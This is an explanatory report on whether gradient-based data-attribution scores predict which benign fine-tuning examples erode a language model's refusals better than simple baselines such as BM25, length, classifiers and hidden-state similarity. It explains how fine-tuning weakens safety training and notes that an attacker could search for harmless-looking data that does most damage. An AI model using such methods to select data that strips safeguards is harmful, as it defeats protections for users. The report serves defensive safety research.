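# Do gradient-based scores predict safety loss from fine-tuning better than simple baselines?

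## What does it mean to predict safety loss from fine-tuning data?

Safety loss from fine-tuning occurs when a language model that used to refuse harmful requests answers some of them after further training on new data. Even harmless data, such as ordinary arithmetic problems and requests for lists, can cause it. Some examples cause far more safety loss than others, so researchers have tried to predict which training data will cause it.

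### How harmless data weakens refusals

A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with smuggling drugs, fairly late in its development. Its makers first train it on a huge amount of text, then on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), and then usually on human judgements about which of several answers is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Fine-tuning here means any training after these stages. For example, a software firm might fine-tune a model on its old support tickets to get replies in the house style.

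Each training example pairs an instruction with a desired answer, and the training procedure changes the model's weights so that the desired answers become more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is an instruction, $a_i$ its answer, $\theta$ the weights of the safety-trained model and $\Delta\theta$ the change. Nothing in the formula mentions refusals, so nothing in it protects them. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is cheaper: it freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it,

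$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $r = 8$, the setting that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, use, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers (nearly 17 million) gets a correction built from about 65,000.

This line of work started with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The paper fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass over public instruction datasets and tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, raised the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised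 it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2.

Fine-tuning on openly harmful data reduces safety much more than fine-tuning on Alpaca. Ten such examples, repeated for five passes, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. But the safety loss from Alpaca is harder to prevent, because the person fine-tuning has no bad intentions and a filter for harmful content has little to catch. Qi and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker could search for the harmless-looking data that does the most damage.

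The effect also occurs in models other than these two, which are now old. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it for Mistral, another open model, after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code. Wang and colleagues found a steep fall in safety when they trained the newer Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. The cause is less settled. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in the internal activations of Llama 3 8B after benign fine-tuning, while activity along a direction associated with compliance increased. On this account, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but complies with them anyway.

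### Attack success rate, and who does the counting

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A higher ASR means a less safe model. The word "attack" can mislead because it comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model out of refusing. In many of these experiments, the tester enters the harmful request without a jailbreak.

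Each model produces hundreds of replies, so a program nearly always decides whether each one counts as an answer. A keyword judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a success for the attacker. For a GPT rating, a large general model grades each reply, typically from 1 to 5, with only the 5s counting towards ASR. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a smaller model built only to label conversations safe or unsafe.

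The measured ASR depends heavily on the judge. Qi and colleagues ran several judges over the same 330 replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning it on Alpaca for one epoch. ASR was 44.55% (147 replies) with the keyword judge, 31.8% (105 replies) with GPT-4, and 1.81% (6 replies) with OpenAI's moderation tool, which mainly detects toxic or explicit language.

Two of the replies show where the keyword judge goes wrong. The first answered a request for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism. The model wrote an article concluding that there is no such link, but the keyword judge counted it as a success for the attacker because it contained no refusal phrase. The second gave real instructions for smuggling illegal substances onto a flight, but the keyword judge counted it as a refusal because the word "illegal" was on its list.

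Llama Guard also makes mistakes, though perhaps smaller ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with two human raters on 97 replies. The classifier labelled as compliant five replies that both raters considered safe, and made no errors in the other direction, so it raised the sample's ASR by about five points.

Changing the judge tends to affect models' scores more than their rankings. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword judge and with GPT-4o-mini, and the two judges gave different scores but similar rankings (a rank correlation of 0.87). Rankings can still reverse when scores are close. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by hidden-state similarity, which compares the model's internal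 activations, and on 100 chosen by gradient matching, which compares the weight changes that examples would cause. The hidden-state examples did more harm by GPT rating (71.0% against 66.5%), but the gradient examples did more by keyword scoring (95.8% against 94.6%). Both differences are smaller than the spread between training runs, so neither method clearly did more harm, although one judge's scores alone could suggest otherwise.

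### The data and the test questions

The same few datasets and question sets turn up again and again in this literature.

| Name | Used for | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | training | About 52,000 everyday instructions with answers that a Stanford team generated with an OpenAI model |
| Dolly | training | About 15,000 instructions and answers that employees of the software company Databricks wrote |
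| GSM8K | training | 8,500 grade-school maths word problems with worked solutions |
| Tulu 3 | training | 939,343 examples of chat, maths, code and other tasks, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| AdvBench | testing | 520 harmful instructions, from early work on automated jailbreaks |
| HEx-PHI | testing | The 330 requests of Qi and colleagues, 30 for each of 11 uses that company policies prohibit |
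| HarmBench | testing | A broad set of harmful requests, with a classifier that other researchers often borrow as a judge |
| DirectHarm4 | testing | 400 bluntly worded harmful requests in four categories |

ASRs on AdvBench and HEx-PHI aren't directly comparable because the two benchmarks use different questions. Some researchers also add a jailbreak to each question, which raises the ASR for reasons unrelated to the training data.

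### What a score could predict

Predicting safety loss can mean any of three tasks, and a score that is good at one can be useless for another.

Someone filtering a dataset only needs to rank its examples by risk, so that they can delete the riskiest tenth or fifth and train on the rest. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) filters Tulu 3 this way and leaves a compute-intensive correction out of its gradient calculation, because a ranking doesn't require an estimate of how much each deletion would change the model. In practice, researchers check such rankings on groups of examples, since one example among thousands hardly changes ASR. Claims about the risk of a single example are therefore inferred from results for its group.

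An auditor, by contrast, has to judge which of several datasets, such as maths problems, chat logs and code, will do the most harm. The scores must therefore be comparable across very different kinds of data. He et al. ranked GSM8K problems by gradient score and trained Llama 2 on the 100 lowest-scoring ones, which gave an ASR of 19.4%. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples gave 13.0%. The maths problems ranked safest therefore did more damage, on average, than randomly chosen general instructions, although the GSM8K figure varied a lot between runs (standard deviation of 16 points). The ranking within GSM8K was broadly right, since the 100 highest-scoring problems gave 53.4%, but it would not have told an auditor which of the two datasets was the greater risk.

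A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data has to accept or reject each job, so it needs to predict whether the finished model will answer, say, 2% of harmful requests or 40%. The data alone is not enough to predict this. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates (larger steps in each weight update) and smaller batches generally reduced Llama 2's safety more, even with the same Alpaca data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ASR, as judged by GPT-4, was 31.8% after one pass over Alpaca and 23.0% after five, possibly because the overtrained model had become worse at answering anything. A forecast would therefore also have to account for the starting model, the training settings, the test and the judge.

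Providers mostly test models after fine-tuning instead of forecasting safety loss. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Microsoft screens the training data first, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and then tests the resulting model too. Testing afterwards is sensible, and a forecast would have to be very good to replace it. But a forecast could save the cost of training a model that would fail the tests. Ranking the training examples could also help, because OpenAI tells customers which categories failed but not which examples were responsible. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Other hosts and firms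 that fine-tune open models themselves will then have to decide how to check for safety loss.

### Selection tests and filtering tests

Researchers check scores in two main ways. One is a selection test, in which they fine-tune separate copies of a model on high-scoring and low-scoring data and compare the ASR of the resulting models. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest gradient scores, using five different random seeds, and tested each resulting model on the 520 AdvBench requests. They did the same with the 100 lowest-scoring examples and with random ones. The top examples gave an ASR of 66.5% and the bottom ones 3.8%, a top-bottom gap of 62.7 points.

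Wang and colleagues use a finer test. They take five subsets of 1,000 examples from different points in the ranking, train a model on each, and check whether ASR falls from each subset to the next lower one. This is worth the extra training runs because a score can rank the extremes correctly but misorder the examples in between, and anyone who deletes a fifth of a dataset is relying on more than the extremes.

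A filtering test is closer to what a developer would do. Reddy and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, fine-tune on the remaining 750,000 or so examples, and compare the result with models trained after other removals of the same size, including a random one. The equal size matters because deleting a fifth of the data at random might itself help a little. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples, larger datasets harmed safety more. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) reports a variant that trains only on the 20% of examples with the lowest risk scores and gives the number of harmful answers as a percentage of the number after training on randomly chosen examples.

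A score can pass a selection test and still make a poor filter. In the selection test, the model trains on only the 100 worst examples, so nothing dilutes their effect. After filtering, hundreds of thousands of examples remain, and many of them may push the model in the same direction as the ones removed. Neither test provides much evidence about forecasting, because both compare models with one another. A score could do well on both without indicating whether the next customer's model will end up at 5% or 50%.

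### Why a large rise in ASR is not enough

Fine-tuning on gradient-selected Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for random ones. This is strong evidence that the score beats chance, but weaker evidence for gradients specifically, because a much cruder method also raised the ASR on the same dataset. He and colleagues searched the instructions for wording such as "Give a list of" or "Calculate", and fine-tuned on 100 random examples of each kind. The lists gave an ASR of 39.4% and the maths examples 56.3%.

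Word matching on maths alone thus produced about four fifths of the rise that the gradient score did. The remaining gap of ten points is about one standard deviation of the maths result over five runs. The gradient score was useful for finding the pattern, because He and colleagues thought of lists and maths after looking at what their similarity scores picked out. But once somebody knows the pattern, searching for "Calculate" takes almost no computation, while a gradient score needs a forward and backward pass through the model for every training example. That extra computation is justified only if the gradient score provides something that the search does not.

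Wang and colleagues compared SQSD, their score based on weight updates, with several baselines, including a reward model, a ready-made program that rates how safe a text looks. Averaged over their models and datasets, the top-bottom gap was 49.86 points for SQSD and 43.76 for the reward model. A comparison with random choice alone would have made SQSD's advantage look much larger. The two methods differed more in the middle of the ranking, with ASR falling at every step in 10 of 12 settings for SQSD but in only 1 of 6 for the reward model.

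## Which simpler scores should a gradient method have to beat?

A gradient score could predict safety loss for reasons that have little to do with gradients. Its top-ranked examples might all be long, full of lists, or slightly dubious in content, and a score that takes much less compute could then find the same examples. Each comparison with a simpler score tests one of these explanations. The scores below are listed roughly in order of compute, from least to most.

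### Random choice

Training on a random subset of the same size shows whether a ranking carries any information about safety, but not what that information is.

A random baseline needs more than one draw because random subsets vary. He and colleagues got an average ASR of 13.0% for random Alpaca examples, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged results over three random draws of 1,000 examples in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*.

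Random baselines also differ between papers. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on random sets of 1,000 Dolly examples and measured an ASR of 54.0% on DirectHarm4. Zhang and colleagues got 21.5% with the same model, dataset, subset size, test questions and judge. Differences in training settings probably explain the gap. Comparing a method's ASR with a random baseline from another paper is therefore not very informative.

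A top-bottom gap can do without a random run, since the gap for a random ranking averages zero.

### Response length and format

A length baseline ranks examples by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in each answer. This is worth trying because Li and colleagues found long answers in the 1,000 Alpaca examples that their score, based on hidden states, ranked as most dangerous. Those answers averaged between 333 and 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues also found longer answers among the high-risk examples in Dolly.

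He et al. found that raw gradients, by contrast, favour short answers, and Wang et al. found the same with their weight updates. Both groups therefore rescaled each gradient to a standard size before comparing it. When Wang et al. left out the rescaling for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the top-bottom gap fell from 68.7 points to 12.5. Length can therefore distort a score badly, even unintentionally. A fair test would include both longest-first and shortest-first sorting as baselines. If a gradient score beats both, length alone does not explain its ranking.

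Searching for format keywords such as "Give a list of" or "Calculate" takes nearly as little compute, but it only shows whether an example matches, so it cannot rank the matches. Counting the numbered lines, bullet points or arithmetic signs in each answer could give a finer score.

A score that only counts list formatting would probably pick many of the same examples as more elaborate scores. On average, 276 of every 1,000 Alpaca examples have answers written as lists. Among the 1,000 examples ranked highest by Li and colleagues' score, the number was 516 for Llama 3, 872 for Llama 3.1 and 558 for Qwen2.5. If a gradient score beats the list counter, it must be detecting more than list formatting, such as which lists do the most damage to safety.

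Some datasets come with labels that could serve as an even simpler score. Every Dolly example has a task label, so ranking the dataset by label doesn't require running a model. Zhang and colleagues found that brainstorming and open questions were much more common among their high-risk examples, while classification and information extraction dominated the low-risk ones.

### Word overlap

BM25 is a standard formula that search engines use to rank documents by the words they share with a query. To score training data, a researcher would use a harmful example as the query $q$ and each training example as a document $d$:

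$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{w\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{w,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{w,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, $f_{w,d}$ the number of times $w$ occurs in $d$, $|d|$ the length of $d$ and $L$ the average length. The first factor gives rare words more weight. The second increases with each occurrence of a word, but by less each time, and is lower for longer texts. Common settings are $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$.

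Suppose a harmful request about burglary comes down to two informative words, "lock" and "steps", and the dataset has 10,000 examples. "Lock" occurs in 20 of them and "steps" in 500, so their weights are 6.19 and 2.99. Three harmless examples then score as follows:

- An answer of average length about repairing a sticking lock uses "lock" three times and "steps" once. It scores 6.19 × 1.57 + 2.99 × 1 = 12.7.
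- A recipe twice the average length uses "steps" three times and never mentions a lock. It scores 2.99 × 1.29 = 3.9.
- A list of five ideas for a birthday party contains neither word and scores 0.

With several harmful examples, the researcher would average the scores.

BM25 might do badly here because lists of ideas, such as the party list, are among the harmless data that weaken refusals most. Researchers also tend to remove openly harmful wording first, as He et al. did with a keyword filter, which leaves less vocabulary to share. On the other hand, harmful answers are often step-by-step instructions, and words like "step" and "first" would link them to harmless how-to answers. A gradient score that beats BM25 measures more than shared vocabulary.

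### Similarity of meaning

BM25 treats "burglar" and "thief" as unrelated words. A text encoder, a fairly small neural network that turns a text into a vector, gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity to a set $H$ of harmful examples:

$$s(z)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{e(z)\cdot e(h)}{\lVert e(z)\rVert\,\lVert e(h)\rVert}$$

where $e(z)$ is the vector for training example $z$. Each term runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. A researcher could also subtract the average similarity to safe examples, which would make this a text-only version of bidirectional anchoring.

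The encoder is separate from the model being fine-tuned, so it ranks the data the same way for every model. Comparing it with a gradient method therefore directly tests the main argument for gradients. Reddy and colleagues argue that finding harmless-looking but damaging data requires measuring how an example changes the model rather than what it looks like. If an encoder given the same harmful and safe examples ranked the data as well as the gradient method, resemblance between texts would be enough to find such data.

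### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model already trained to judge whether text is harmful. It usually has billions of parameters, so it takes more compute than a small encoder, but it needs no harmful examples from the user. The studies use three kinds. Zhang and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 each instruction with its answer and sort the pairs by the probability it assigns to "unsafe". Wang and colleagues sort by the output of a reward model, and Reddy and colleagues use a general language model as a judge.

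Several of these papers dismiss content filters in advance. Li and colleagues, for example, point out that toxicity filters target clearly harmful content, which benign datasets lack. This is a fair objection to filtering with a fixed threshold, since a classifier that flags only examples with more than a 50% chance of being unsafe may flag almost nothing in Alpaca. The objection is weaker when the classifier is used to rank examples, because an example with a 3% probability still ranks above one with 0.1%, and that difference might matter. In Zhang and colleagues' selection tests, the examples Llama Guard ranked highest always did more harm than random ones.

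Benign datasets also contain some questionable material. For example, Zhang and colleagues' score gives a high rank to a Dolly example that explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb to skip school. A filter for serious harm would not remove it, but a classifier could easily rank it above a question about cats. If a gradient score beats a good classifier, it is detecting risk that is not obvious from the content.

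### Hidden-state similarity

A language model passes text through layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token. He and colleagues take the final hidden state at the last token of the answer, $h(z)$. For each harmful example, they select the training examples whose hidden states have the highest cosine similarity to its own. The formula is like the one for the text encoder, but the vectors come from the model to be fine-tuned.

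Computing hidden states takes only a forward pass, in which the model reads the text. Computing gradients also takes a backward pass, which traces how each weight affected the error. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimate that the two passes together take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone, or about twice as much with LoRA. On one GPU, they scored 200,000 examples in about four hours with hidden states and about nine with gradients. Gradient methods are getting faster, however. Reddy and colleagues run the backward pass through only the last four blocks of the network and process all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight GPUs.

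Hidden-state similarity is a demanding baseline because it already uses information about the particular model. If gradients beat it under equal conditions, the backward pass must add useful information. He and colleagues' comparison was unequal because their gradient score subtracted similarity to safe examples and their hidden-state score did not. They found that the gradient score needed this subtraction to rank data properly, so the hidden-state score may have lacked the most useful part of the method.

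### LARF and compliance shift

Two later methods based on hidden states add the comparison with safe examples that He and colleagues left out, and also choose which layer to read. Both need access to the model's internals and a set of harmful requests with two kinds of answer, so they should count as competitors to gradient methods, not as simple baselines. A gradient score that loses to one of them may still beat every simple baseline.

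Li and colleagues call their method LARF (layer-aware representation filtering). It has three steps.

1. **Choose a layer.** They collect harmless requests that the model tends to refuse by mistake. They strengthen the weights of one layer by 10%, count the refusals, weaken the same weights by 10% and count again. They subtract the second count from the first and divide by the size of the change. If strengthening gives 70 refusals and weakening gives 40, the layer's sensitivity is 30 / 0.1 = 300. They repeat this with changes of 20%, keep the larger result and choose the layer with the highest sensitivity. This was layer 13 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 for Qwen2.5.
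2. **Build two reference points.** They pair a set of harmful requests with harmful answers from an uncensored model, and pair the same requests with refusals. They run both sets through the model, take the chosen layer's hidden state at the end of each answer, and average each set. This gives $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$.
3. **Score each training example.** With $r_i$ as the hidden state of example $i$ at the same layer,

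$$\text{score}_i=\cos(r_i,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r_i,r_{\text{safe}}).$$

To check their choice of layer, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca using each layer from 11 to 31 and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the top 1,000 examples from each ranking. Layer 13 gave the highest ASR on all three test sets. When they dropped the safe reference point, the ranking got worse at both the top and the bottom, much as it had for He and colleagues' gradients.

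Zhang and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning makes models more compliant in general. Based on this, their method, DataShield, estimates how much more compliant each example would make the model.

The first step is to find the direction. They take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and average the activations over the tokens of each answer. At layer $l$, the compliance vector is the difference between the two means:

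$$v_l=\bar{h}_l^{\,\text{harmful}}-\bar{h}_l^{\,\text{refusal}}$$

Each $\bar{h}_l$ is the mean over the 100 answers of that kind.

Next they choose the layer where this vector separates compliant answers from refusals most cleanly:

$$\text{CAS}(l)=\frac{v_l^{\top}S_l^{\text{inter}}v_l}{v_l^{\top}(S_l^{\text{inter}}+S_l^{\text{intra}})v_l}$$

$S^{\text{inter}}$ measures the spread between the two groups, and $S^{\text{intra}}$ measures the spread within them. The ratio is close to 1 when nearly all the variation along the vector comes from the difference between complying and refusing. It peaked at layer 14 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and at layer 19 for Qwen2.5. Each peak is within one layer of LARF's choice. Because the two procedures have little in common, this agreement is some evidence that these middle layers matter for refusal.

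The last step gives each example its compliance shift score:

$$\text{CSS}(x_i)=\left(h(y_i')-h(y_i)\right)\cdot v$$

Here $y_i'$ is the answer in the training data, $y_i$ is the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning, and $v$ is the compliance vector at the chosen layer, scaled to length 1. A high score means the training answer is more compliant than the model's own. Generating an answer to every instruction would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues replace $h(y_i)$ with the activation at the last token of the instruction.

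They tested this shortcut on seven datasets with accepting and refusing answers. The average shift had a correlation above 0.9 with GPT-4's compliance ratings in all three models. But for Alpaca and Dolly, the answers in this test were stock phrases such as "I cannot comply with that". The test therefore shows that the shift can tell acceptance from refusal, but not that it can rank ordinary benign answers, nearly all of which comply.

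LARF and DataShield score examples in similar ways. Because $v$ is the harmful mean minus the refusal mean, multiplying an activation by $v$ subtracts its similarity to refusals from its similarity to harmful answers, as LARF does. DataShield mainly adds a comparison with the model's own starting point. Both methods are faster than He and colleagues' gradient score. When Zhang and colleagues timed the sorting of 10,000 Alpaca examples on one GPU, LARF took about 10 minutes, DataShield 30 minutes and the gradient score three and a half hours.

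SEAL, another competitor in these studies, needs far more compute. It trains a separate ranker to favour examples that help a model do well on a safe reference dataset while it learns the new task. For Alpaca, this took Li and colleagues six hours on eight GPUs, while LARF took half an hour on one.

### What a broader benchmark found

Data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, and safety is one of several uses for them. Jiao and colleagues built the DATE-LM benchmark to compare these methods with alternatives that need less compute on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a factual statement. They found that no method was best on every task.

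In the table below, gradient similarity means cosine similarity between gradients, and LESS is a variant that adjusts for how the training algorithm scales its updates. The pre-training results are for a model with 1 billion parameters, and the rest are for Llama 3.1 8B. Higher numbers are better.

| Task and measure | Random | BM25 | Hidden states | Gradient similarity | LESS | Other non-gradient score |
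|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data: average accuracy, % | 49.83 | 50.26 | 50.23 | 50.26 | – | 50.63 (EDU) |
| Fine-tuning data: MMLU, % | 60.2 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 62.4 (RDS+) |
| Fine-tuning data: GSM8K, % | 59.6 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 59.5 | 59.6 (RDS+) |
| Fine-tuning data: BBH, % | 65.6 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.2 | 66.9 (RDS+) |
| Unsafe data among ordinary chat: AUPRC | – | – | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.627 | 0.827 (WildGuard) |
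| The same with refusals added: AUPRC | – | – | 0.585 | 0.442 | 0.372 | 0.817 (WildGuard) |
| Source of a fact: recall in top 50 | – | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.491 | – |

For selecting pre-training data, BM25 and gradient similarity tied, but using gradient similarity made the whole procedure take about 11 times as much compute. EDU, a classifier that rates the educational value of web pages, did slightly better than both. The order was different at an earlier checkpoint, where EDU tied with MATES, an attribution method that trains a small model to predict each example's influence. For selecting fine-tuning data, neither gradient method beat the average for random selection on any of the three tests. RDS+, which takes a position-weighted average of the hidden states of all tokens, did best on two of them. Most of these differences are small.

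The toxicity task is closest to this report's question. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each score ranked them. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every ordinary one, and about 0.01 for a random ranking. For Llama 3.1 8B, hidden-state similarity had an almost perfect AUPRC, but this fell to 0.585 when they added about 100 refusals of harmful requests to the ordinary data. The gradient methods' AUPRC fell too, because they often gave high scores to refusals on the same topics as the unsafe answers. The AUPRC of WildGuard, a moderation model, hardly changed. The attribution scores used only unsafe examples as reference points, so subtracting similarity to refusals might have prevented some of these errors.

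The choice of classifier mattered as much as the choice of method. In the version without refusals, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.269, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.782 and WildGuard scored 0.827. A gradient method could therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on the classifier it is compared with.

A method that is good at finding unsafe examples may also not be the best at making a model safer. For each method, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe and retrained the models. LESS gave the lowest ASR of the four methods in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even though hidden states had been far better at detection for the 8B model. This is the best evidence in DATE-LM for using gradients, but the results look noisy. With JailbreakBench as the unsafe data, hidden states ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet removing their top 30 raised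 the 8B model's ASR from 60.0% to 74.0%.

On the factual task, word matching (BM25) worked well only when the source of a fact shared its wording. Sources tend to do so in FTRACE, an older test, where BM25 found 87% of them in its top 50 for the 8B model and gradient similarity found 26%. Jiao and colleagues then built a test with deliberately altered facts, such as Google in place of Microsoft, to break this overlap. BM25 dropped to 31% and gradient similarity reached 63%, level with hidden states. Benign fine-tuning data are probably more like the second test, since they share little wording with harmful requests.

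DATE-LM does not settle how well these scores would work on benign data. Its toxicity task uses openly unsafe examples, which moderation models are trained to detect, and omits BM25.

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025), Pan, Shi and colleagues point out that similarity scores struggle with long answers because most words in a harmful answer are harmless and dilute the signal from the few that make it unsafe. The earlier version of the paper, before "with Denoised Representation" was added to the title, reduces this noise by choosing better reference examples. Llama Guard 3 picks fewer than 200 suspicious training examples out of more than 40,000, people check them, and the confirmed ones become the harmful reference examples for a gradient score. This method detected planted jailbreak data better than classifiers alone, by up to 7.5% in AUPRC.

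### Which studies included which baselines

Five studies score benign data and then measure ASR after fine-tuning. The table shows what each one compared in its main experiments.

| Study | Random choice | Length or format | BM25 | Text encoder | Safety classifier | Hidden states | Other competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | Format keywords | No | No | No | Yes, without safe examples | None |
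| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | LARF (their own) | He and colleagues' gradient score, GradSafe, SEAL |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Reward model | LARF, hidden-state anchoring | He and colleagues' gradient score, Self-Inf-N |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Llama Guard 3 | LARF, DataShield (their own) | He and colleagues' gradient score, GradSafe, SEAL |
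| Reddy and colleagues | Yes, as random removal | No | No | No | LLM judge | No | He and colleagues' gradient score |

GradSafe and Self-Inf-N are themselves gradient methods, so they do not help to show whether something simpler would do.

A "yes" in such a table can also reflect a weak comparison. Zhang and colleagues give 18 results for SEAL's highest-ranked data, and 16 of them match Li and colleagues' figures to two decimal places, even though the two papers' random baselines differ in every setting. Zhang and colleagues probably copied the SEAL figures from the earlier paper. Their table for the lowest-ranked data also has nearly the same SEAL numbers, so we can't use their paper to measure the gap between SEAL's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked data.

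The five studies rarely test the baselines that need the least compute. None ranks data by BM25, a separate text encoder or answer length, and only He and colleagues try format keywords. Adding these comparisons would take little extra compute. An ordinary computer can rank all of Alpaca with BM25 in minutes, and most of the added compute would go to a few more fine-tuning runs.

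## How do the gradient-based scores work?

Gradient-based scores estimate whether training on a harmless example would make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Most of them come from the same short calculation, which predicts how one training step on one example changes the model's loss on another.

### One training step

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ for a model with weights $\theta$. As in the fine-tuning formula earlier, the loss is the negative log-probability of the example's answer, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Training moves the weights the opposite way. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of plain gradient descent on $z$ gives

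$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

Now take a second example $z'$, such as a request for burglary instructions paired with a helpful answer. If the step is small, the loss on $z'$ changes almost linearly, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(z';\theta')\approx\ell(z';\theta)+\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

Substituting the training step for $\theta'-\theta$ and rearranging gives the basic score:

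$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle.$$

The left side is the fall in loss on the harmful example. The angle brackets on the right denote an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. He et al. adapted this formula from TracIn, an earlier method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training data.

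Suppose a model has only two weights. A harmless list of party ideas has the gradient (2, 1) and the burglary example has the gradient (3, −1), so their inner product is 6 − 1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the party list lowers the loss on the burglary answer by about 0.05. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, the burglary answer becomes about 5% more probable. The party list contains nothing about burglary, but training on either example lowers the first weight, which reduces the burglary loss by more than the party list's change to the second weight increases it. A harmless example with the gradient (−1, 2) would have an inner product of −5, and training on it would make the burglary answer about 5% less probable.

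### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes one small step on one example, but real fine-tuning takes many steps on batches of examples. He and colleagues take 25 steps, training on 100 examples in batches of 20 for five passes, while Reddy and colleagues take 2,297. The training algorithm also matters. Wang and colleagues derive their score from a plain gradient step but fine-tune with AdamW, which rescales the change to each weight according to its past gradients. LESS, the method that He and colleagues simplified, corrects for this rescaling.

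The gradients change along with the weights during training, so an example that would have had a large effect on the model at the start may have little effect after the model has seen fifty others like it. LESS accounts for this by also using gradients from later in training, while He and colleagues use only gradients computed at the starting weights.

The third assumption is that the loss is a good proxy for the model's behaviour. The formula predicts the probability of one harmful answer, word for word, whereas ASR depends on whether the model refuses. Training on an example written in clear English could make almost any clear English text more probable, including both the burglary instructions and a polite refusal to give them. He et al. acknowledge that lowering the loss on harmful examples may not be the same as raising ASR.

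These errors matter less for a ranking than for a forecast. If the approximation overstates every example's effect by half, the order stays the same. The ranking gets worse when the errors differ systematically between kinds of example, and each of the next three adjustments is meant to remove one such difference.

### Subtracting similarity to refusals

He and colleagues deal with the problem of shared language and topic by using two sets of anchors. The harmful set has 10 requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer. The safe set has the same requests with safe answers from a model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of the safe answers are nearly identical refusals, while others explain in varied ways why the model won't help. Averaging the gradients over each set gives $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$. With $g(z)$ as the gradient of a training example, the bidirectional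 score is

$$s(z)=\langle g(z),g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe}}\rangle=\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}-g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

In the second form, anything the two average gradients share, such as the effect of the topic, cancels out, leaving mostly the difference between complying and refusing. This is why the method pairs each request with both kinds of answer.

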